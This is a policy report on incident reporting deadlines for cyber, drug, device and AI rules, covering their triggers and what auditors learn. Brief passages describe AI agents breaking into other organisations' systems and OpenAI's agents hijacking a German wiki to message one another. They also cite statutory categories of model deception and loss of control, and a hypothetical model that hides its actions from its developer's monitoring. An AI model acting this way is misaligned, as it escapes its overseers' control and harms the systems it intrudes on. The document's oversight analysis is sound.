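# Mandatory incident reporting deadlines and their effects on AI oversight

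## What a reporting deadline does and who relies on it

Incident reporting laws require an organisation to tell a public authority when one of its products or systems has failed badly. The reporting deadline is the longest the organisation may take to report after a specified event, called the trigger. Many cyber rules allow about 72 hours, and the EU's AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days depending on the harm.

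Other American industries had to report safety problems long before AI developers did, and *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice back to medicines. In 1938, after an untested drug had killed more than 100 people, Congress began to require evidence that drugs were safe before they were sold. In 1962 it required drug companies to report adverse reactions. Carmakers have had to report dangerous defects since 1974. Rules for AI developers are recent, and many jurisdictions still have none. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on serious incident reporting, 78 of which record that no rule exists.

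### Why authorities want reports

CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, explained the purpose of incident reports when it proposed detailed rules under a 2022 statute, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. An agency that hears of one attack can warn firms with the same weakness before attackers reach them, and can respond faster to a campaign that is still under way. Police can use the reports to find and prosecute the attackers, and over the years the reports show where the threat lies. The final rules were still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) has a similar list for AI, with more weight on the firm itself: early warning, quick corrective measures, public trust, and clear accountability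 for the company that provides the system.

Incident reports serve four main purposes, which call for different speeds: warning others, directing a response, finding patterns and holding firms to account. A warning is useful only while other people can still act on it, so it has to arrive within hours or days, but it can be rough. Directing a response requires the same speed and a little more detail, because responders have to know where the failure is and whether it is still going on. Speed matters less for finding patterns. An analyst comparing two hundred failures loses little if each report takes three weeks to arrive, but needs firms to describe their failures in the same terms. An investigator who wants to hold a firm to account needs a complete story and intact evidence, so speed helps mainly because logs disappear.

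The Cyber Threat Alliance's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2022), a set of recommendations from security firms and nonprofits, also says that each purpose requires a different level of detail. It therefore recommends that the agency state its purposes in the regulation itself.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine safety-critical US industries and describes a deeper conflict, between learning and accountability. Systems that aim at both are rare, because the prospect of a fine deters people from volunteering what they know. No choice of deadline removes that conflict, but lawmakers can ease the one over speed. They can stage the reporting, with a short first notice and fuller reports as the investigation proceeds, or they can scale the deadline to the harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026)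 proposes scaling, from 24 hours for the most severe AI incidents to 15 days for the most benign. However, a firm often doesn't know on the first day how severe an incident is, so it may not know which deadline applies.

### The five parts of a reporting rule

Any reporting rule has five parts that shape what the authority receives:

- The threshold fixes what counts, that is, which failures a firm must report.
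- The trigger is the event that starts the deadline running, such as becoming aware of an incident or determining that one occurred.
- The length is the time the firm has after the trigger.
- The content is the information that the report must hold.
- The recipient is the authority that gets the report.

Gailmard and colleagues also list who must report and what penalties and protections apply. These mostly affect whether a report arrives at all.

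Suppose, for example, that a company sells an AI agent that runs the heating in blocks of flats. On 3 January it ships an update. That night and on the following nights, the agent misreads its sensors and shuts off the heating in forty buildings for several hours. On 6 January a tenant goes into hospital with hypothermia. On 9 January a building manager writes to the company's support desk about the cold flats and the sick tenant. On 12 January an engineer reproduces the fault. On 26 January the company concludes, after an internal review, that the fault put the tenant in hospital.

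The reporting threshold determines what the authority receives. If the rule covers only deaths, the authority receives nothing. If it covers serious harm to health, which the European Commission reads as including a condition that requires a hospital stay, the authority receives a report about one tenant. The model definition that the US Department of Homeland Security proposed for cyber incidents also covers events that "could reasonably lead to" harm, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*. Under wording like that, the company would have to report all forty buildings, even if everyone had stayed well.

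Small failures may go unreported if each is assessed separately, even when their combined harm is serious. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested which of ten incidents, most of them real, a set of reporting criteria would catch. One was the chatbot Grok's generation of non-consensual deepfakes, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. Any single image might rate as moderately severe, and an assessor could reach the severity that called for escalation only by grouping the images. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to group incidents that share a root cause, but Gomez and colleagues found no equivalent in the AI laws they examined. In the heating case, without the hospital stay, forty cold buildings judged one at a time might never lead to a report.

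Researchers disagree about how low the reporting threshold should be. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* favours extending the AI Act's duty to all types of incident. Gailmard and colleagues, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, would start with a narrow set of severe events and leave the rest to voluntary reports. They worry that trivial filings would hide the important ones. But a narrow threshold would also exclude most of the incidents that could reveal patterns. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents had caused major harm and 82% had caused none. A vague threshold is worse than either a broad or a narrow one, because a firm can escape the deadline by arguing that nothing reportable happened. When US rules left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand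 over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problem it had disputed.

A report's due date depends on both the deadline's trigger and its length, though the length gets most of the attention. The table gives the last permitted day for the heating company's report under three triggers. CISA's statute uses the middle one, reasonable belief.

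| Trigger | Date in the heating case | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company first hears of the failure | 9 January | 12 January | 24 January |
| The company reasonably believes that an incident occurred | 12 January | 15 January | 27 January |
| The company determines that an incident occurred | 26 January | 29 January | 10 February |

If a firm reaches its determination 17 days after first becoming aware of an incident, a 72-hour rule that runs from determination makes the report due five days later than a 15-day rule that runs from first awareness. Comparing deadlines by length alone can therefore give the wrong order. Starting the clock at determination also gives the firm some control over the due date, since the firm decides when its review ends.

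The date also affects what the company can report. On 12 January it has one complaint and a fault that an engineer has only just reproduced. By 24 January it probably knows how many buildings lost heat. But if it waits until then to report, other landlords with the same agent go twelve days of winter without a warning.

If the authority insists on a full causal account in the first report, it gets either a late report or a guess. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, recommend that a first report hold only what a firm can reasonably know: which system failed, how people were using it, what type of harm followed and roughly how much, and the suspected cause. The firm would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The European Commission, in its draft, likewise tells providers to file an incomplete first report if a complete one would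 be late. The Cyber Threat Alliance expects reports to change substantially after the first version and suggests a final report within six months of the incident's resolution. Without a duty to follow up, the authority in the heating case would have a one-page notice about a suspected bad update and would never see the conclusion of 26 January.

What can happen after a report depends on who receives it. A safety regulator could order the company to withdraw the update, and could fine it. A body with no power to punish could only circulate a warning, but it might receive more reports. The usual example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports for enforcement. Wei and Heim put the total at more than two million reports since 1975. But this arrangement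 doesn't guarantee participation. They also note that only 23 of some 800 companies joined a similar scheme for railways, also run by NASA.

One failure may also have to be reported to several agencies. The Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements at 22 agencies, according to the law firm Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023). Agencies also need people to read the reports. CISA expects its own rule to produce about 210,000 reports and cost the federal government $1.2 billion over eleven years.

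### Three delays between a failure and public knowledge

The time between a failure and its public disclosure has three parts. Detection delay lasts until the organisation learns of the failure. Reporting delay lasts from then until the failure is reported to an authority or an affected party. Publication delay lasts from that report until public disclosure.

Suppose the heating company files on 24 January, the last day under a 15-day rule that runs from first awareness, and the authority publishes a summary on 24 May. The detection delay is 6 days, the reporting delay 15 and the publication delay 120, for a total of 141 days. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would bring publication forward by at most 12 days. A deadline normally limits only the reporting delay, and only part of that delay if the clock starts after first awareness. If the 15 days ran from determination, the company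 could report on 10 February, 32 days after the building manager's message, and still be on time.

Detection delay depends on how well a firm watches its systems and listens to its users. Automated monitoring misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents included all sorts of service failures, many presumably harmless, so the figure is only a rough guide to serious AI incidents. Even the starting point can be uncertain. The Commission's template has fields for an incident's start, end and detection dates, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it doesn't formally define them. A firm could read "end" as the day it fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

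How soon a report is published depends on the recipient's rules. Of the eleven reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compare, the US drug-reaction database is open to the public, while the aviation system releases only anonymised reports. The cyber incident statute exempts reports to CISA from public disclosure, so even a prompt report may never lead to a public one.

### How auditors first hear of a failure

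An auditor here means anyone outside the developer who checks its systems or conduct. There are three kinds of auditor, and a reporting deadline helps some more than others.

The deadline most directly serves a regulator's investigators, because the report goes to their own agency or to one that can pass it on. If no report comes, investigators depend on complaints, journalists or employees willing to speak. CISA can then request the missing information and subpoena it under its statute.

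A contracted evaluator, which tests a developer's models by agreement, normally has no right to see incident reports, because reporting laws direct them to authorities. It may find the failure in its own tests. Otherwise it learns of the failure from the developer, if the contract requires disclosure or the developer chooses to tell it, or else from the news. Bommasani and colleagues value outside evaluation partly for its freedom from commercial and contractual ties, but a contracted evaluator has such ties. Independent researchers don't, but without a contract or an official role they mostly have to wait for publication or discover the failure themselves.

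Legally required audits happen on a schedule. In 2025, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that included annual third-party audits of frontier AI companies. If such an auditor visited the heating company every November, January's failure would be ten months old, and the auditor would learn of it from the company's files. A reporting deadline helps indirectly by producing a dated document that the auditor can compare with the logs. For anything else, the auditor depends on what the company wrote down. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, observe that organisations face legal uncertainty when they document and share incident data, which gives them a reason to write less. Repairs can also destroy evidence, so the AI Act forbids a provider to alter a system in ways that may affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed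 the authorities.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts show what firms must do and by when, but not whether they comply. Economic models calculate what a firm gains or loses by reporting late, and their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about fines and the chance of detection. Reporting records show compliance, but they miss the cases that matter most, the failures that nobody reported. Surveys and interviews can reveal practices that firms keep out of their files, such as an instruction to put nothing in writing, though people may not answer candidly. Dated accounts of single incidents show who knew what and on which day, but not how common such a sequence of events is.

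## Deadlines for cyber incidents, medicines and medical devices

Lawmakers set reporting deadlines for cyber incidents, medicines and medical devices before they set any for AI, and they have reused some of them. The AI Act's limits of 2, 10 and 15 days, for example, match those in the EU's medical device law. Most cyber deadlines run for hours or a few days, while most drug and device deadlines run for one to four weeks, because the authorities use the reports differently.

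### Cyber incidents

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has the best-known 72-hour deadline. Under Article 33, a controller (an organisation that decides why and how to use people's data) must tell its data protection authority about a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk are exempt. The report covers the kind of breach, the rough number of people and records involved, the likely consequences and the controller's response. A controller that doesn't know all this in time can send the information in phases, and one that reports after 72 hours has to give reasons for the delay. A firm with a good explanation may therefore be able to report on day five without breaking the law.

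The 72-hour deadline starts when a controller becomes "aware" of a breach. In its guidelines on breach notification, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, considers a controller aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. Before that, the controller may investigate for a short time to find out whether a breach happened, and the Board doesn't count it as aware during that time. If a customer writes on Monday morning that she can see a stranger's records, and the controller confirms the leak on Tuesday morning, the 72 hours run from Tuesday morning. This spares authorities some false alarms, but it also gives a firm that investigates slowly a later deadline, unless the authority can show that the firm delayed needlessly.

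NIS2, the EU's second cybersecurity directive, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Under Article 23, an organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of the notification. The early warning can be very short and mainly states whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The notification adds a first assessment of severity and any technical traces of the attack, and the final report gives the likely root cause. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation files a progress report then and the final report later.

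The comparable US statute, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), gives firms 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It would cover a broad group of owners and operators in 16 sectors, according to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026). None of these firms has to comply yet. CISA missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, and in July 2026 it was aiming for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule reached the White House only on 1 October. Many commenters on the proposal had wanted a narrower scope and a better fit with other federal rules. For now, Mascellino notes, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary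 for everyone else.

In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that gives companies with listed shares four business days to disclose a cyber incident after determining that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies disclose it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form they use to announce important events. The filing becomes public almost immediately, whereas a report under the GDPR, NIS2 or CIRCIA goes to an authority that may never publish it.

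The SEC's deadline runs from the date a company determines that an incident is material, so the SEC also requires companies to make that determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. What counts as unreasonable is open to dispute, and an outsider would need to see the internal discussion as well as the filing to check whether a company complied.

### The proposal to give firms 96 hours

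In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Controllers must currently report breaches that are likely to result in a risk to people. Under the proposal they would report only those likely to result in a high risk, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* explains. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed both changes. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, they think the changes would reduce firms' paperwork without reducing people's protection.

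The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It kept the proposed 96-hour limit, as Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The 72-hour limit was therefore still the law in early November 2026.

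The higher threshold may well matter more than the extra day, as Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026), a briefing from a security vendor, points out. The 96-hour deadline means the authority hears of a breach a day later, while the higher threshold means some breaches are never reported to it. A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would still require controllers to document the breaches they don't report. An investigator who had a reason to ask for those records could therefore read about the breaches afterwards.

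The June draft also provides for a common reporting template and two lists, one of circumstances in which a breach is likely to create a high risk and one of circumstances in which it isn't. These could help with a common problem, which is that two firms with similar leaks may disagree about whether the risk is high, so one files a report and the other doesn't. The authority then can't tell whether a firm that didn't file had a low-risk breach or underestimated the risk.

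The Omnibus would also change where firms send their reports. The Commission wanted a single portal for the whole EU, but the member states prefer one entry point in each country, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The NIS2 deadlines would not change, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Under the member states' plan, a hospital that loses patient data in a cyberattack could use one national entry point, but it would still face separate deadlines of 24 hours for the NIS2 warning, 72 hours for the NIS2 notification and 96 hours for the GDPR report.

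### Medicines

Countries built their national systems for reporting adverse drug reactions after the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, and the World Health Organization began its international monitoring programme in 1968. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (Bernaus and Bournissen, 2026) compares the current rules of Canada, the US, the EU, Japan and China. All five sort reactions by whether they are serious and whether they are expected. A reaction is serious if it kills, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is otherwise medically important. It is unexpected if the product's current reference information, such as the label of a marketed drug, doesn't list it.

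For a marketed drug, all five authorities allow 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is serious and unexpected. The limit is also 15 days in clinical trials, but it drops to 7 if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. In those cases the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, sends a fuller follow-up later. The shorter limit makes sense because other volunteers may be taking the same drug.

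The rules differ more on reactions that doctors already know about. The US lets companies put serious but expected reactions to marketed drugs into periodic reports. The EU requires reports of these reactions within 15 days. It also requires individual reports of non-serious reactions from the European Economic Area within 90 days, which none of the other four authorities does. China separately requires a preliminary notice within 24 hours and a complete report within 15 days for deaths that a marketed drug may have caused.

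A company can't file any of these reports until it has a valid case, which needs four minimum elements:

- an identifiable reporter, such as a nurse or a relative
- an identifiable patient
- a suspect medicine
- a suspected reaction

If a case lacks a reporter, an identifiable patient, a medicine or a reaction, the company is supposed to seek the missing information and hold the report back. Once it has all four, it must not wait for further details. Suppose a nurse phones on 1 May to say that somebody had a seizure after taking the company's tablets. The case is incomplete because "somebody" isn't an identifiable patient. On 5 May the nurse calls back to say that the patient is a 54-year-old woman on her ward. The case is now complete, so 5 May is Day 0 and a 15-day report is due on 20 May.

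Even this simple test leaves some room for disagreement. Most authorities would reject the bare phrase "a patient", but Canada's accepts it. In Japan, the reporting period for foreign cases starts only when the company has checked the elements and formally accepted the case into its system, so a backlog can postpone the due date.

Still, the drug trigger is much easier to audit than awareness of a data breach. An auditor can check a call log to see when the fourth element arrived, but it's far harder to establish when a group of engineers became reasonably certain that a breach had occurred. The drug trigger also doesn't require proof that the medicine caused the reaction, since a suspicion is enough to make a case valid.

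US trials are stricter on that point. The sponsor must see a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event before it sends an expedited report, and this is the hardest judgement in the process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledged the difficulty in guidance issued in December 2025. It plans to look mainly at how sound the sponsor's process and reasoning were, and to avoid second-guessing each decision. FDA inspectors therefore need the sponsor's written reasons, including its reasons for not sending a report.

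### Medical devices

The EU's device regulation sets shorter deadlines for more serious harm. Manufacturers have 2 calendar days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 for other serious incidents. In the US, the deadline depends mostly on whether something needs fixing urgently. Manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days, but only 5 working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or if the FDA asks for a fast report.

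The US rule also covers malfunctions that hurt nobody, if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. This makes considerably more incidents reportable. For a regulator looking for patterns, that is probably more useful than a shorter deadline, because engineers can learn almost as much from a near miss as from an accident.

In the US, hospitals and other facilities that use medical devices must also report deaths, to both the FDA and the manufacturer, within 10 working days. A manufacturer that keeps quiet therefore runs the risk that the hospital has already reported the death. The regulator can also compare two accounts of the same event, which it could not do if only the manufacturer had to report.

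### Early warnings and patterns

The table puts the main rules side by side.

| Rule | What a firm must report | Trigger | Reporting deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Becoming aware | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incidents in the sectors covered | Becoming aware | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report a month after the notification | National cyber authority or response team |
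| CIRCIA (duty not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | Reasonable belief; payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cyber incidents at listed companies | Determining that the incident is material | 4 business days | Investors, in a public filing |
| Drug trials | Suspected reactions that are serious and unexpected | Sponsor's first knowledge | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15 | Medicines regulator |
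| Marketed drugs | Serious unexpected reactions; in the EU, also expected and non-serious ones | Having the four minimum elements | 15 days; 90 days for non-serious reactions in the EU | Medicines regulator |
| EU devices | Serious incidents | Becoming aware | 2, 10 or 15 days | National device authority |
| US devices | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Becoming aware | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | FDA |

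Except for the SEC's rule, which serves investors, the cyber rules are meant to give early warning of a single ongoing incident, and one report can be enough to protect other firms.

A single drug report usually proves little. The patient was already ill, may have taken other medicines and might have had the same problem anyway. In its 2025 guidance, as Bernaus and Bournissen describe it, the FDA warns that sponsors can seldom attribute an event to a drug on the basis of one or a few occurrences. It adds that over-reporting, or submitting every serious event without reviewing the data as a whole, can hide important information. Sponsors should instead review their accumulated data at regular intervals. Several slightly raised liver values, each unremarkable, may together point to liver damage that worsens with the dose. A known side effect may also become more frequent, which nobody can detect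 from a single case.

When a regulator is looking for patterns across many reports, missing reports do more damage than late ones. Suppose 200,000 people take a drug for a year, and on average five people in a group that size would develop liver failure in a year without the drug. The regulator could learn almost nothing from one report. Twelve reports would be alarming, because chance alone would produce twelve or more only about once in 180 years. If each report arrived twelve days sooner, the regulator would see the pattern twelve days sooner. But if companies failed to send half of the reports, the regulator would have only six and might not see the pattern at all, because chance produces six or more in over a third of years. Real databases are harder to interpret, since regulators often don't know how many people took the drug, but the same conclusion holds.

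Drug regulators agreed on the four elements, a shared meaning of "serious" and a common electronic format so that reports could be compared. Some cyber authorities are moving toward similar standards. In November 2026 CISA introduced a new form with questions about attackers' behaviour that use the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. According to Mascellino, the agency hopes better data will let it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate.

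Each design includes elements of the other. The 7-day limit in drug trials, China's 24-hour notice and the EU's 2-day limit for devices are early warnings inside systems built mostly to find patterns, and NIS2's early-warning rules also require a final report for learning. Early-warning rules give an auditor a dated document about one event, with little detail at first. Under pattern-finding rules, the auditor gets thousands of comparable records, each with little information about why a particular product failed.

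### One AI failure under both sets of rules

An AI failure can fall under both designs at once. Suppose a company runs clinics in the EU and the US, makes the AI tool that reads their chest scans, and has shares listed in New York. An intruder copies 4,000 patients' scans from the tool's server and scrambles the index that links scans to patients. The tool's findings then go into the wrong patients' files, and a woman with a blood clot in her lung goes home after receiving another patient's clear result.

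At 9 a.m. on Monday 2 March, a patient phones about a stranger's scan in her file. By 3 p.m. an engineer has found traces of the intruder and confirmed the leak. On Monday 9 March the company learns that the woman with the clot is in intensive care, suspects the mix-up, and realises that it must correct other patients' results urgently. On Tuesday 24 March its executives conclude that the incident is material to investors. Assuming that the incident meets each rule's threshold, the last permitted dates are these:

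- Tuesday 3 March, 3 p.m.: the NIS2 early warning.
- Thursday 5 March, 3 p.m.: the NIS2 notification and the GDPR report. A CIRCIA report would be due at the same time if the final rule were in force. With a 96-hour limit, the GDPR report would move to Friday.
- Monday 16 March: the US device report, under the 5-working-day limit.
- Thursday 19 March: the EU device report, under the 10-day limit for a serious deterioration in health.
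- Monday 30 March: the SEC filing.
- Early April: the final NIS2 report.

Two of these dates depend on the company's own judgements. If it decided that no urgent action was necessary, the US device report would be due on 8 April, more than three weeks later. If it decided that the mix-up was a serious threat to public health, the EU device report would be due on 11 March. The company has to make these judgements before it knows how many other patients got the wrong result.

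The recipients also learn different things. On 5 March the privacy and cyber authorities hear about an intruder and 4,000 leaked scans, but the company doesn't yet know about the woman. The EU device authority may hear about her two weeks later, in a report that focuses on a misdirected result. Investors read about the incident on 30 March, possibly before anyone else outside the company and the authorities. Unless the authorities talk to each other, each sees only part of the failure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft template for AI incidents has a field for reports under other laws. In a case like this, an authority would at least learn from that field that the others have a file.

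Now suppose there was no intruder and the tool simply misses a few more clots than it should. No data leaks, so the cyber rules don't apply. Each missed clot looks like an error that human radiologists also make, and the clinic may have no reason to suspect the tool. A 10-day limit doesn't help if nobody recognises the event that starts it. To find this failure, somebody has to collect the missed diagnoses from many clinics and compare their number with what a properly working tool would produce.

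## Reporting duties for AI developers

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers serious incidents, would add little to the device rules in the case of the missed blood clots. A company whose AI tool is a regulated medical device reports deaths and injuries under device law, and reports only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73. The article matters more for AI that no older safety law covers, such as software that screens job applicants.

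Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, meaning AI used in listed sensitive areas or built into regulated products. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the companies that train such models. These rules mostly cover deaths, injuries and very large losses. But in the best-known incidents of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without physically hurting anyone, and lawyers disagree about whether the developers had to report them.

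### High-risk systems in the EU

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists them:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
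- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, as DLA Piper notes, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to set up a reporting process. If a screening tool rejects one applicant because of her age, that may infringe her rights, but the definition doesn't make clear whether one rejection is enough to require a report.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. It must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was responsible, and within 10 days at the latest. The limit is 2 days for a disruption of critical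 infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

The outer time limit for reporting may start before the provider knows of the incident. Under Article 73, it runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a city runs its traffic lights with an AI system, and a cyclist dies on 1 June at a junction where the lights were green in both directions. The city's engineers learn of the death that afternoon but don't tell the provider until 9 June. If the city's awareness counts, the provider must report by 11 June, two days after hearing of the death. If only the provider's own awareness counts, it has until 19 June at the latest. The phrase "where applicable" leaves this unclear, so a cautious provider would require its customers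 to report such incidents to it within hours.

Article 73 allows a provider to submit an incomplete first report and complete it later but, unlike NIS2, sets no deadline for the full version. An authority could therefore be notified promptly but wait a long time to learn the cause.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authority before altering the system to study a fault, which gives it a reason to report early. It's less clear whether this rule covers an emergency fix. The rule applies to investigations that alter the system, and a company could argue that switching off a dangerous feature isn't an investigation.

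An authority that receives a report under Article 73 has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident, so the Commission could in principle compare incidents across the EU. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its reporting duty is presumably postponed too.

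The Commission's guidance is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice. The Commission doesn't seem to have issued a final version since.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that these providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They send these reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Commission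 has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a reporting deadline in days. With a fixed deadline, an auditor needs only two dates to show that a report was late. Under Article 55, the auditor also has to know what the company was doing between those dates and whether it justified the wait. Outsiders may not be able to get the dates. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but wouldn't say when OpenAI sent it, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

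The fixed reporting deadlines for these models come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then send updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report afterwards.

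The Code has limited legal force, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* explains. Article 55 lets a company rely on a code to show that it complies with the Act, but authorities presume compliance only when a company follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has officially recognised. No harmonised standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that haven't signed it. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, so it has committed to the five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches. A developer that hasn't signed only has to report without undue delay, though the AI Office could still use the Code's limits to judge what is reasonable.

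Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the same maximum applies to unreported incidents with high-risk systems, and authorities can also order a product withdrawn or publicise their enforcement actions.

The Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information, as TNW notes. A developer with only partial information on day two might therefore prefer to wait for the rest, even though early warning depends on rough first reports.

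### California, New York and Illinois

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and is already in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Neither state requires developers to report incidents involving models trained with less, even very capable ones, though California encourages them to.

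The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, gives the four categories:

- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury
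- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model taking one of the listed actions, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

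The states' deadlines differ in length and trigger. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. New York gives it 72 hours from determining that one has occurred or from learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. Both states require a developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

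"Discovering" could mean learning of the event or learning that it meets the legal definition. The difference matters most for deception, because a developer may need weeks of analysis to decide whether a model's behaviour shows a higher catastrophic risk. New York's reasonable-belief test allows less delay, because the reporting period starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if its review is unfinished.

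Suppose that on 4 March 2027 an engineer reads logs in which a model hides its actions from the developer's monitoring. On 25 March a committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident. The last permitted dates depend on how an authority reads each law:

| Law | If the logs were enough to start the clock | If the clock starts at the committee's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 7 March | 28 March |
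| California, 15 days | 19 March | 9 April |

The report is due earlier under the strict reading of California's law than under the loose reading of New York's. The argument that New York's "or" lets a developer choose the later date seems weak, since the reasonable-belief test would then have almost no effect.

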